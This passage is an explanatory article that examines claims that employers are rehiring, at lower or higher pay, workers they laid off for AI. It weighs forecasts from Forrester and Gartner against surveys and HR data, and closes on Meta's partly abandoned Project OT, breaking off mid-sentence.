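# Employers rehiring workers replaced by AI, and what they pay them

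## The August 2026 reports and the forecast behind them

Some employers that cut jobs and cited artificial intelligence (AI) as the reason have since paid people to do the same work again. Consultants and journalists call this "AI rebounding" or the "boomerang" effect. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and tracks job cuts, counted about 55,000 cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, according to Recruiting News Network, a trade site for recruiters. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the US figure for 2026 had passed 120,000 by the autumn, about 21% of all cuts that year. Jobs that come back are much harder to count because employers seldom announce them.

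In August 2026 the technology news site The Next Web published *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, whose headline continues "and paying them less to come back". According to the article, 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI, and employers will quietly reverse half of all such layoffs. It says the jobs return abroad or at "significantly lower wages", so the worker bears the cost of the employer's mistake. Much of the rest covers related subjects, such as polls on the fear of losing work and a revised European directive on works councils. The article gives no example of an employer that rehired anyone, and no worker's old or new wage. It credits every statement about rehiring and pay to Forrester, an American research and advisory firm.

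### How a forecast became a headline

The headline is based on a sentence in Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, a late 2025 blog post with highlights from a longer report for paying clients. Forrester's analysts, who publish predictions each year, wrote that they "expect half of AI-attributed layoffs to be quietly reversed", with the jobs returning "offshore or at lower wages".

That is a forecast, because the reversals Forrester's blog post describes had not yet happened in late 2025. To show that employers pay returning workers less, a researcher would need a list of people who lost their jobs to AI, a record of which of them came back, and their pay before and after. The post contains none of this data.

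Over the following months, the forecast was worded more confidently. Forrester's January 2026 press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, changed "half" to "over half" and said the firm's predictions "reveal" the coming reversals, a word better suited to a finding than a forecast. By August, The Next Web's headline had put the claim in the present tense, though TechSpot, another technology site, wrote that Forrester had "predicted" the reversals. The word "significantly" also seems to have been added. It appears neither in Forrester's blog post nor in the passages of the full report quoted in *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* by ITPro, a business technology site. Those passages use the phrases "lower-wage human workers" and "at lower salary".

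The headline also replaced jobs with people. Forrester expects the jobs to return, whereas The Next Web wrote about the return of the people who used to hold them. A few terms help to keep such things apart:

- An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that the employer itself says was due to AI, whether or not AI took over the work. Example: the payments company Block laid off about 4,000 people, nearly half its staff, and cited its investment in AI.
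- AI washing means blaming AI for a job cut that has other causes. Example: a company short of money dismisses a fifth of its staff and tells investors that AI will do their work, although it has no AI system that could.
- In a rehire, the same person returns to the employer that let them go. Example: a support agent who lost her job in March is back at the same company in October.
- A refilled job is one where the employer again pays a human for work it had cut, whoever that human is. Example: the company gives the agent's old work to a new recruit.
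- A cancelled cut is a planned or announced job cut that the employer withdraws before it takes full effect. Example: Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped its plan to cut 45 roles, a case that Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire* covered alongside the forecasts.
- Offshoring means moving work to people in a country with lower wages. Example: an American insurer closes a claims desk in Ohio and pays a team in the Philippines to handle the claims.

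The insurer's case shows how far the headline can differ from the forecast. The company counts towards Forrester's half because it has refilled the jobs at lower wages, yet nobody has come back for less money. The claims handlers in Ohio are still out of work, and their successors in the Philippines may well be earning more than they did before. Forrester's forecast covers either offshore work or lower wages, and Forrester has given no split between the two in its public texts. The forecast could therefore come true in full whether almost no one or a great many people returned to a former employer on a smaller salary.

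### Why Forrester expects cheaper replacements

Forrester's case starts with why companies made the original cuts. In *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030*, principal analyst J. P. Gownder describes a conversation the firm often has with clients. A client says the chief executive has announced that the company will lay off 20% of its staff and replace them with AI, and asks how to do it. Forrester's analysts ask whether the company has a mature, vetted AI application ready to take over those jobs. Nine times out of ten, it has none and has not started on one. Gownder concludes that most of these layoffs are "financially driven and AI is just the scapegoat".

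An employer in that position has cut staff but still needs their work done, such as answering customers' calls and checking invoices. Sooner or later it must pay people to do that work again, even though it made the cuts to save money. According to the passages of Forrester's report that ITPro quoted, much of the work goes to cheaper workers, abroad or on lower salaries, "under the guise of AI". The analysts call them "ghost workers", meaning low-cost staff who do work that customers think a machine is doing. Forrester does not explain why the employer would choose them over its former staff, but the likely reason is that bringing everyone back on their old pay would visibly wipe out the saving.

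Forrester illustrates its forecast with Amazon's cashierless shops, where customers took goods and left without passing a till while an automated system was supposed to work out what they owed. Forrester pointed out that remote workers in India turned out to be doing much of the job. Amazon disputed that account in 2024, saying that the workers mostly labelled video to train the system and checked only the small minority of visits in which the software could not reliably identify what a shopper had taken. On either account, the example fits the forecast poorly. Forrester expects employers across industries to dismiss workers, find the AI inadequate and then hire cheaper people to replace those they dismissed. Amazon had not done this, and its shops are instead an example of human labour behind a product that looked automatic.

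Evidence from outside Forrester supports the part of the argument about motives. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed 300 human resources (HR) managers in the United States in September 2025 and published the results in *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026). Economic conditions were the main reason for redundancies at 43% of organisations, and company restructuring at another 31%. Among HR leaders, 69% said that organisations were using AI to justify a broader range of changes. Of the companies that had made layoffs, 23% had relied on general assumptions about what AI can do instead of analysing the particular roles.

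Gownder's "nine out of ten" is weaker evidence than it looks. It is his impression of the clients who ask for help, and firms that already had a working AI system would have less reason to ask how to replace a fifth of their staff. The observation also dates from 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then. An employer that had nothing to install at the time could have bought a far more capable system a year later, so some of the reversals that looked unavoidable when Forrester made its forecast may not have been needed.

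AI washing also makes a later reversal harder to interpret. Suppose a retailer lays off 200 people because sales have fallen, tells the press that AI will take over, and hires 150 people when sales recover. AI had little to do with either decision, but in a count of AI-attributed layoffs the retailer looks like a company that trusted AI too much and had to retreat. If the new staff earn less, the retailer may just be trying to save on wages. Forrester's view that companies made most of the layoffs for financial reasons implies that many reversals will be of this kind.

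None of the evidence so far is directly about wages. The surveys and client conversations make it plausible that employers cut jobs too early. Forrester infers from employers' wish to save money that the people hired to fill those jobs will cost less. This is reasonable for work that a company can send abroad, but less obviously right when the company has found it needs the experience of the particular people it dismissed.

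### Where the 55% comes from

The 55% figure in The Next Web's article looks more like a finding than the rest, because somebody must have asked employers whether they regretted their layoffs. It is hard to establish who asked and which employers answered.

Published accounts of Forrester's report differ on what the 55% is a share of. ITPro reports the figure as 55% of companies that cut staff in favour of automation. Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire*, an aggregator's extract from the news site The Register, gives 55% of employers and attributes the figure to "Forrester's analysis". Harver's *Why 55% of Employers Now Regret AI-Driven Layoffs*, a blog post from a company that sells hiring assessments, cites the magazine Computerworld for 55% of "surveyed employers".

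The same percentage had circulated for months before Forrester's predictions came out. In April 2025, Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) announced the results of an earlier and larger survey. The polling company Vitreous World had questioned 1,163 senior leaders that February and March at medium and large organisations in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore. Of these leaders, 39% had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies.

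The size of the group matters a good deal. On Orgvue's percentages, about 454 of the 1,163 leaders had made such cuts, and about 250 of them admitted mistakes. As a share of everyone in the survey that is

0.39 × 0.55 ≈ 0.21,

or 21%. Anyone who takes "55% of employers" to mean employers in general would overstate Orgvue's result by a factor of more than two and a half.

Orgvue reported that leaders admitted to wrong decisions about redundancies, which is not quite "regret" either. A leader who cut the wrong team or moved too fast may still think that the company was right to shrink. Within weeks, journalists were reporting the finding as regret. Shein (2025) wrote in *‘We Acted Too Quickly’*, a TechRepublic article published that May, that 55% of the companies that had laid off staff "now regret the decision".

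Forrester may have borrowed the number from Orgvue. The percentages match, ITPro's description of the group is close to Orgvue's, and the press had been using the word "regret" for Orgvue's result for about half a year. ITPro's article is only weak evidence that the two figures are independent. It discussed both firms and treated Orgvue's survey as separate research, but it gave Orgvue's figure only as "more than half" and mistook the international sample for a British one. A better reason to doubt the borrowing is that Forrester seems to have had its own survey data. The same Forrester report includes a finding that 57% of people in charge of AI investment expected AI to increase headcount over the next year, while 15% expected a decrease, and nothing like it appears in Orgvue's announcement.

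The public texts do not establish whether the figure is Orgvue's. If it is, articles that cite Forrester and Orgvue as two studies in agreement are counting one survey twice. Either way, the percentage most probably covers only employers that had already made such cuts, because the others had nothing to regret. It also measures regret rather than rehiring, and an executive can regret a layoff without refilling the job.

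### Gartner's forecasts, and the direction of pay

Gartner, a competitor of Forrester, has also made rehiring forecasts, most of them with later deadlines. Its first forecast, in Gartner (2025), was about cancelled job cuts and followed a poll in which 95% of 163 customer service leaders planned to keep human agents. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) made a forecast about customer service jobs that employers had already cut. Gartner made a broader prediction about all employees replaced by AI in the middle of the year, and devoted a press release to it on 28 October (Gartner, 2026).

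| Forecast | What the firm expects | Deadline | Pay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, June 2025 | Half of organisations that expected to shrink customer service significantly will abandon the plan | 2027 | None given |
| Forrester, late 2025 | Employers will reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs | 2026 | Offshore or at lower wages |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Half of companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will hire for similar work under different job titles | 2027 | None given |
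| Gartner, October 2026 | Employers will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI | 2029 | Often a higher cost |

In this table, Gartner's half is a share of companies and Forrester's is a share of layoffs, though some news reports present the two as similar conclusions. Suppose ten companies each cut 100 customer service jobs and blame AI. If five of them later hire ten people each for similar work, Gartner's February forecast has come true, with 50 of the 1,000 jobs refilled. Forrester's forecast would require 500 of those jobs to be refilled.

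Gartner's February forecast also applies to fewer organisations than its headline might suggest. In October 2025 the firm surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders, and only 20% had reduced agent numbers because of AI. Most reported steady staffing while they served more customers. If the survey is typical of the field, the half covered by the forecast would be 10% of all such organisations. Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, added that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent reductions, which is close to what Forrester's analysts believe about AI washing.

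Gartner changed the wording of its 30% forecast as it repeated it. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) expected employers to rehire "up to 30%" of displaced employees by 2029, which would hold even if they rehired only 5%. By September Gartner had dropped "up to" and wrote that the employees "will need to be rehired", which leaves open whether anyone will rehire them. In October it wrote that they "will be rehired", under a headline that makes this depend on whether organisations overhaul their workforce planning. Taken literally, all three versions refer to the same people coming back. But in June Gartner also wrote of "roles" that employers may need to rehire, so it may have meant refilling jobs, not necessarily with the same people.

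Gartner has not explained publicly how it arrived at 30%. Its October announcement includes a July 2026 survey of 297 heads of human resources, but the survey result it gives is about planning and provides no rehiring rate. Gartner reported that only 19% of their organisations had workforce planning that helped leaders to understand how work is changing and to account for AI's impact. The same announcement introduces a planning framework that Gartner has just developed. Orgvue similarly sells planning software and publishes surveys on the cost of bad planning. Both companies' numbers may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason to want the method as well as the percentage.

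Forrester expects the jobs to return at lower wages and Gartner expects rehiring to cost more, but they could both be right about the same job. When Gartner (2026) gave its reasons on 9 September, it listed the costs of recruitment, training and onboarding, and did not mention wages. In a hypothetical case, a company dismisses someone on $60,000 a year and later fills the post at $54,000, after spending $12,000 on a recruiter and on training. The wage is 10% lower than before, but the company spends $66,000 in the first year, which is 10% more.

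Even so, Gartner and Forrester make opposite assumptions about how easily employers can find workers. Gartner's analysts start from a labour force that is growing slowly or shrinking around the world, so employers must compete for the people they need, which would normally push up wages as well as recruiters' fees. Forrester's analysts assume employers have a wide choice of cheaper workers, many of them abroad. Which assumption holds will depend on the job. A company can probably send routine customer calls to another country. It will have more trouble finding a cheap substitute for an engineer who knows why its systems were built as they were, and that engineer can ask for more money.

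Gartner's deadlines are still some way off, but Forrester's forecast was for 2026. As of early December 2026, Forrester does not appear to have published a comparison of its prediction with what happened. That comparison would be difficult because, if employers reverse their layoffs quietly, as Forrester expects, there are no announcements to count. Analysts would have to use payroll records or ask the employers.

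## How often employers refill jobs they cut for AI

It is hard to know how often employers refill jobs they cut for AI, Associated Press reporter Bussewitz (2026) wrote in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*. The main evidence is a handful of company surveys and one analysis of employee records, with results that range from about 5% to 68%. Employers have good reason to keep quiet when they refill these jobs. For example, Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at the British employment-test developer SHL, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have welcomed the cut, so the company would rather not admit that it went too far.

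That spread exists partly because researchers count different things. Suppose a mail-order company cuts 100 customer service jobs, saying AI will do the work, and a year later has refilled 40 of them. It invited 12 of its former agents to return, and 5 accepted. A researcher counting companies would record one more employer that reversed its AI layoffs. Others would record 40% if they counted refilled jobs, 12% if they counted invitations, and 5% if they counted rehired workers. All of these results would be accurate, but The Next Web's headline about employers rehiring "the people AI replaced" would apply only to the 5 agents who returned.

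### Companies that restored some of the jobs

Robert Half, an American staffing firm that recruits mainly office workers, has published the most widely quoted figures. The first came from a study that Fortune (2026) dates to April. According to TechSpot, the firm surveyed 2,000 hiring managers, and about 29% reported refilling roles that their companies had eliminated. The rate was highest in finance (44%), human resources (35%) and technology (32%). A second survey followed in July. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that 32% of US hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. Robert Half designs these surveys itself and pays an independent research firm to carry them out, at companies with at least 10 employees. In Canada, where the firm questioned 1,365 hiring managers, the share was 34%, according to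 Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*

Published accounts disagree about what these are percentages of. Hong and Human Resources Director give them as shares of the employers that had cut jobs for AI. TechSpot gives the 29% as a share of all companies surveyed, and Kelly Services (2026), a rival staffing firm, gives the 32% as a share of all US hiring managers. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* refers to "3 in 10 employers" that eliminated positions and later added them back, which could mean either.

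The narrower reading is much more plausible. If almost a third of all employers had cut jobs for AI and then restored them, an even larger share must have made such cuts. Yet in Gartner's October 2025 survey, only 20% of customer service leaders had reduced their number of agents because of AI, and customer service is one of the easier fields to automate. In Orgvue's 2025 survey of senior leaders, 39% reported AI-related redundancies. If the true share of employers that cut jobs for AI lies between those two figures, the 32% of them that restored jobs make up about 6% to 12% of all employers.

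The increase from 29% to 32% between April and July is too small to show that reversals are becoming more common. Only some of the managers in each survey worked for companies that had cut jobs for AI, so chance could produce a three-point difference. Robert Half may also have changed the question. TechSpot says the April result covered "the exact same roles", while the July result includes similar ones, which would tend to raise the share.

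Managers who had restored jobs gave much the same reasons in both surveys. In July, 40% said the positions required institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 39% cited relationship management, and 38% said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected. In April, 35% also mentioned disappointing productivity gains.

But 39% of the July group cited increased business demand, which can require more staff even if a company's AI system works as planned. The managers could choose several reasons, so the survey does not separate companies where AI fell short from those that simply had more work. Some of the 32% may simply have had more work.

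An employer that cut 500 positions could also answer yes after bringing back only 3. The results don't show whether the new job went to the person who lost the old one. Robert Half makes money by filling such vacancies, and *The AI hiring paradox* argues that demand for talent remains strong, so the firm has an interest in the result.

Orgvue found the same percentage in its much smaller survey of HR managers in September 2025. Of the organisations that had made redundancies on the promise of savings from AI, 32% said they had needed to rehire staff. Only some of the 300 managers surveyed can have worked for such organisations. If the share was 39%, as in Orgvue's earlier survey of senior leaders, the 32% is based on about 117 answers. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the true figure could easily be 25% or 40%.

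WorldatWork, an association for pay and benefits specialists, presented the two results as one 32% finding from Orgvue and Robert Half. They come from separate surveys, so the agreement is mildly reassuring. However, Orgvue's announcement concerns companies that had not made the savings they expected, while Robert Half's survey covers jobs restored for any reason. With samples like these, the exact match is probably a coincidence.

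### How many of the jobs came back

Careerminds is an American outplacement company, which employers pay to provide career advice and job-search help to the people they dismiss. For *AI-led layoffs* (2026), it surveyed 600 HR professionals whose organisations had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, and asked how much of each cut employers had reversed. The survey ran on 12–14 February 2026, according to Innovative Human Capital. More than three in four respondents said that some of their organisation's layoffs were due to technology such as AI replacing roles.

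Among companies with AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had already refilled between 25% and 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. That makes 68.3% that had refilled at least a quarter. These bands allow a rough estimate for the jobs themselves. If every company cut the same number of roles, the lowest possible share of refilled roles is

0.327 × 25% + 0.356 × 50% ≈ 26%.

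The highest possible share, with every company at the top of its band and the remaining 31.7% just below a quarter, is

0.327 × 50% + 0.356 × 100% + 0.317 × 25% ≈ 60%.

Based on Careerminds' figures, employers had refilled an estimated quarter to three fifths of the jobs they cut for AI. Forrester's forecast that employers would reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs falls within that range. The estimate would change if the companies with the largest cuts reversed unusually many or few of them.

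Careerminds found that more than two thirds of companies that had cut jobs for AI had refilled at least a quarter of the lost roles, while Robert Half found that fewer than a third of such companies had restored any. Both figures are shares of companies, so different units cannot explain the gap, and the two figures cannot both be right for the same population.

Some of the difference may come from who responded. An HR professional can see hiring across a whole organisation, whereas a hiring manager may know about only one department and answer no while another department refills its posts. Careerminds also asked about "technological advancements like AI", which could include ordinary software. More than three quarters of its respondents had made technology-related layoffs, which suggests either that they read the question broadly or that the sample had unusually many such companies. AI accounted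 for only about 21% of announced US job cuts in 2026 in the figures that Tilo reports, though that is a share of jobs, not of companies.

In a Careerminds survey, about 70% of HR leaders said their organisation had begun rehiring for the roles within six months, and 2.1% said it had waited more than a year. The second figure means little because the survey covered organisations with layoffs in the previous 12 months, few of which had had time to wait that long. Because the layoffs were recent, some of the companies that had refilled less than a quarter of the roles by February may have refilled more since.

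In another widely repeated result, Careerminds found that bringing the roles back cost 30.9% of organisations more than cutting them had saved, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead. Careerminds claims in a heading that 75% of organisations found that the redundancies "cost more than they saved", but only the 30.9% lost money. The 75% presumably comes from adding the companies that broke even, which gives 73%. Careerminds sells software that maps employees' skills and models restructuring plans, and recommends it at the end of the report.

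### How many people went back

Careerminds counted refilled roles, but some news coverage reported its findings as if it had counted rehired workers. People Matters, a trade publication for HR staff, reported that two in three employers that cut jobs because of AI were already "rehiring laid-off workers". The survey does not support that wording, since an employer can refill a role with someone new. Visier, which sells software for analysing staff data, has published better evidence on laid-off workers who were hired back.

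Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* uses records from 142 large organisations with a total of 2.4 million employees, rather than managers' own accounts. About 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the company that had let them go. Business Insider's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* reports that the data covered 2018 to 2024 and that Visier counted returns within 15 months. Those who returned did so after just under six months on average. The rehiring rate was 68% higher for managers than for other staff, and 120% higher for high performers than for everyone else.

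These records cover layoffs of every kind and stop before the large AI-attributed cuts of 2025 and 2026, but they are useful as a baseline. Before chatbots became a common explanation for layoffs, companies were rehiring about one in twenty of the people they laid off. When Visier released the analysis in late 2025, Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reported that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had risen recently. Visier researcher Andrea Derler told Axios it was hard to tell what had caused the rise.

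Neither Robert Half nor Careerminds published a comparable figure for employers that cut jobs because of a recession or a merger. Those employers also sometimes cut too deeply and have to hire again, so it is unclear how much of the 32% is specific to AI.

Visier's and Careerminds' figures together suggest that most refilled jobs go to somebody new. If employers refill at least 26% of the jobs they cut and rehire 5.3% of the people, then former employees fill at most about a fifth of the refilled jobs. This estimate is rough because it combines AI-related cuts from 2025 and 2026 with older layoffs of all kinds. AI-related cuts might lead to more rehires if employers discover that they need the particular knowledge of the people they laid off. But for former employees to fill half of the refilled jobs, the rehiring rate would have to be at least 13%, more than double what Visier observed.

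Figures on "boomerang" employees can make returns look more frequent than this, because they often include people who had resigned. Boomerang employees rose from 26% of new hires in March 2022 to 35% in March 2025, according to research by the payroll company ADP cited in Business Insider. That is a share of new hires and includes workers who had left by choice, so it cannot be used to estimate how many laid-off people get their jobs back.

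### SHL's one in five

SHL published a far higher figure on 29 October 2026, from a survey of workers. The research firm Propeller Insights questioned 2,036 employed adults online for SHL in June and July, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). In the United States, 19.1% said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, compared with 13% in the United Kingdom and 16% across both countries. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, the figure was 24%.

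SHL asked about invitations to return, so the figure includes people who said no. Only 8% of the workers concerned said they would refuse under any circumstances. But an employer and a worker may fail to agree on terms after an invitation, and the survey does not show how many people went back.

Headlines also changed the meaning of the 19.1%. Hong correctly describes it in the article as nearly one in five US workers, but the headline above it says "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back". That would be a share of replaced workers, whereas SHL's figure is a share of all its American respondents, most of whom had never lost a job to AI. On the headline's version, a country with 100,000 replaced workers would have about 19,000 invitations. SHL's actual result implies a vastly larger number, and a simple calculation shows how large. About 160 million Americans have jobs,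 so

0.191 × 160 million ≈ 30.6 million people.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 from January to October 2026, a total of 176,237 over 22 months. SHL's result implies that about 170 times that many people were replaced by AI and asked back.

Challenger's count probably understates how many people lost work to AI, because it includes only cuts that employers announce and attribute to AI. A small firm that lets two bookkeepers go will not usually announce it, and a client that stops sending work to a freelance illustrator is not laying anyone off. SHL's respondents could also be thinking of events before 2025. However, AI washing inflates Challenger's AI total somewhat by adding cuts that had other causes. The monthly pace also varies a good deal. Forkast gives the total for January to May 2026 as 87,714,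 or about 17,500 a month, which leaves an average of about 6,700 a month from June to October.

Undercounting cannot plausibly account for a factor of 170, however. Gallup quotes official US figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges, for all reasons, in March 2026. At that rate, it would take 16 months for all dismissals to reach 30.6 million. Even if SHL's respondents were looking back to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the same rate gives roughly 82 million dismissals by July 2026. AI would have to have caused more than a third of them, and employers would have to have changed their minds in every one of those cases.

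Allowing for sampling error does not help much either. According to SmarterArticles, CNBC reported a 5% margin of error for the survey. Subtracting five points from the American result leaves 14.1%, or about 22.6 million people.

The most likely explanation is that many respondents said yes because of something milder than losing a job and getting it back. Workers might reasonably feel replaced and asked back if their employer gave part of their work to an AI tool and later returned it, or moved them to another team for a few months. Some people also click through online surveys without reading, and careless answers distort the results most when the experience is rare. About 197 of the 1,029 Americans surveyed said yes. If 800,000 people nationwide, or 0.5% of the workforce, had actually been replaced and rehired, only about 5 of the 197 would have been describing a real case.

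SHL surveyed only people in work, which could have made the estimate too low. The sample left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still unemployed, including those who had turned down an invitation to return. Leaving them out would affect an estimate of how many people AI had replaced more than the number asked back, and the effect is too small to make the 30 million figure plausible.

Visier's rehiring rate implies a much smaller total than SHL's. If 5.3% of the people in Challenger's 176,237 cuts returned to their old employers, that would be about 9,300 rehires in the United States. This estimate could be far off, because Challenger misses many cuts and some employers never carry out the cuts they announce. But for the total to come near SHL's, Challenger would have to be missing more than 99% of AI-related layoffs, and employers would have to ask back everyone they dismissed.

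### What the sources recorded about pay

Visier's is the only one of these sources that compares what people earned after they returned.

| Source | Whom or what it covers | Result | What the sponsor sells | Pay after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US HR managers | 32% of organisations that cut jobs for AI savings rehired staff | Workforce planning software | No figure |
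| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals whose organisations made layoffs | 68.3% of companies with AI-led layoffs refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Outplacement and planning software | No figure for wages, only total cost |
| Robert Half, April and July 2026 | Hiring managers, 2,000 of them in April | 29% and 32% of those at organisations that cut jobs for AI saw the same or similar jobs restored | Staffing | No figure |
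| Visier, 2018–2024 | Records of 2.4 million employees | 5.3% of laid-off people returned | Staff data software | Up 5%, against 2% for colleagues who stayed |
| SHL survey, June and July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults | 19.1% in the US and 13% in the UK said that their employer replaced them with AI and asked them back | Employment tests | No figure, only the raise that workers wanted |

Visier found that returning employees received an average pay increase of 5%, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. This is evidence against the idea that employers generally pay returning workers less. Some people may still have taken a cut, since the figure is an average, and those who refused low offers may be missing from the data. The figure also does not cover what employers pay when they refill a job with a cheaper recruit or move it abroad, which is most of what Forrester was forecasting.

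Visier's *The Layoff Boomerang Report* also says that returning employees "consistently outearn those who stayed in place". That could be true even if employers don't reward people for coming back, because managers and high performers return more often than others and tend to have higher salaries to begin with. The comparison between a 5% and a 2% increase is more informative because it measures raises from each person's own earlier pay, but strong performers might have received larger raises even if they had never left.

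Even the average worker who returned in Visier's data may have lost money overall. Six months without a $60,000 salary is $30,000 in lost pay, not counting any severance, unemployment benefits or temporary work. The returning worker in the example earns $1,800 a year more than the colleague who stayed, so without other income it would take more than 16 years to make up the lost pay.

The extra pay for rehired workers costs employers little. Visier estimates that it cost the finance industry $19 million in 2024, assuming that firms laid off 83,000 people and rehired 7.5% of them at an average salary of $100,000 plus a 3% premium. On those assumptions, the premium is about 0.2% of the $8.3 billion in annual salaries that the firms cut. A company can still lose money on refilling a job, even if it pays the new employee no more than the old one, because of recruitment, severance and lost output.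 Careerminds' cost results probably include these items.

In SHL's survey, 51% of the workers who said their employer had asked them back wanted a substantial pay increase. That is about 166 people across both countries. The survey is sometimes cited as evidence that returning workers earn more, but SHL did not establish how many got the increase. The doubts about who really lost a job to AI apply to this group too.

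The more specific claim that restored jobs pay 20% to 35% more than before, often credited to Robert Half, appears to have no original source. *The AI hiring paradox* contains no pay figure for restored jobs, and neither do TechSpot's and Hong's accounts of the April and July surveys. Robert Half asked hiring managers whether jobs had come back and why, but calculating a pay increase would require comparing old and new salaries.

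An older Visier figure falls within the range and may have contributed to the claim, though nothing shows a direct link. Fortune (2022) reported that boomerang employees earned an average of 25% more when they returned. That was during a wave of resignations in which 4.2 million Americans quit in a single month, and many returning workers had left voluntarily for a better offer. They could negotiate while employed elsewhere, often after a longer absence. A 25% increase would raise a $60,000 salary to $75,000, compared with the $63,000 implied by Visier's later data on laid-off workers.

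## Meta: a plan to replace staff with AI, partly abandoned

In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 26 August 2026), Katie Paul reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had planned two rounds of AI job cuts and dropped the second. She drew on scores of internal documents, posts and recordings, and on interviews with more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

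TechRadar's *Meta thought AI could do the job instead of humans*, an opinion column based on Paul's investigation, treats the case as a warning about trusting AI too much. It wrongly says that AI agents were to replace "reportedly 60%" of Meta's workforce; that figure applied only to certain teams. The column mentions cancelled layoffs but no rehired workers.

### Project OT

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior executives drew up the plan in January 2026 at their annual retreat in Hawaii. They called it Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small teams of people would supervise the agents. In some scenarios, many teams would shrink by as much as 60%.

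Some of the displaced staff would move to new units. Others would lose their jobs in two waves, in May and November, while Meta closed vacancies and pushed out people it considered poor performers. One human resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut about 25% of its staff.

Meta's executives had admired how startups in Asia organised themselves around AI. An internal document, the AI-Native Playbook, proposed replacing product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and one unit head would oversee 30 to 50 of them. TechSpot reports that Meta had tried the idea in 2025 with five pods, which were expected to build prototypes in four weeks. The test was limited because a prototype can fail without much harm, while Meta's apps have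 about 3.6 billion daily users.

The most drastic scenarios also required a very large rise in productivity. If a team of ten shrinks to four and has to produce as much as before, each remaining person must do

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

times as much work.

Meta confirmed the project, the two waves and the 60% figure, but said the figure came from scenario planning. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company said several major units were excluded and that the scenarios always allowed for moving people instead of laying them off. It also said it had moved thousands of employees to priority work on new teams and had never assumed it would carry out every scenario.

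That is a fair objection to the claim that Meta had decided to replace 60% of its staff. But by June Meta had put parts of the plan into effect. At least 11 units had adopted pods, and the company had carried out the first wave of layoffs.

### The May layoffs

Employees first heard about the cuts from the press in March, when Reuters reported that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its staff. The layoffs were meant to offset the cost of Meta's AI infrastructure and prepare for more automation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). Meta called the report speculative.

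On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg met senior executives and stopped the planning for November. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of its workforce. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the company also scrapped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies. Meta moved about 7,000 employees into AI roles, and Zuckerberg then told the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year".

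In June, Mark Zuckerberg admitted in a memo that Meta had made mistakes. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'* that the overhaul would affect about 20% of employees. The layoffs and transfers total 15,000 people, or 19% of the roughly 78,000 who worked at Meta in March.

The number of jobs saved by the cancellation is unknown, because Meta says its leaders dropped the second wave before working out its size. The human resources executive's projection of a 25% total cut gives a rough estimate. It would have meant about 19,500 layoffs, leaving 11,500 for November after the 8,000 in May. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of the company.

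It is also debatable whether the 8,000 lost their jobs to AI. Meta wanted agents to do more of the work, but it also wanted to save money to spend on AI. Even if each of the 8,000 had cost Meta $500,000 a year, an assumption for illustration, the company would save $4 billion a year. That is only about 3% of the $135–145 billion it expects to spend on infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026, a forecast reported in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Meta also meant to use some of the savings for large pay packages for top AI engineers, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

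Twenty-six employees whom Meta had selected for dismissal sued the company in July. They allege that AI systems chose whom to lay off and that the cuts targeted people with disabilities and people who had taken medical or family leave. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes the legal complaint, which says the list did not come from managers "who knew the work". If that is true, Meta was more likely to dismiss people whose knowledge it would later need.

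### More code, more incidents

Meta's engineers used AI to write much more code, but users saw a far smaller increase in new features. In a June post, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wrote that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36%. For every feature that reached users, Meta was therefore making more than twice as many code changes as a year earlier:

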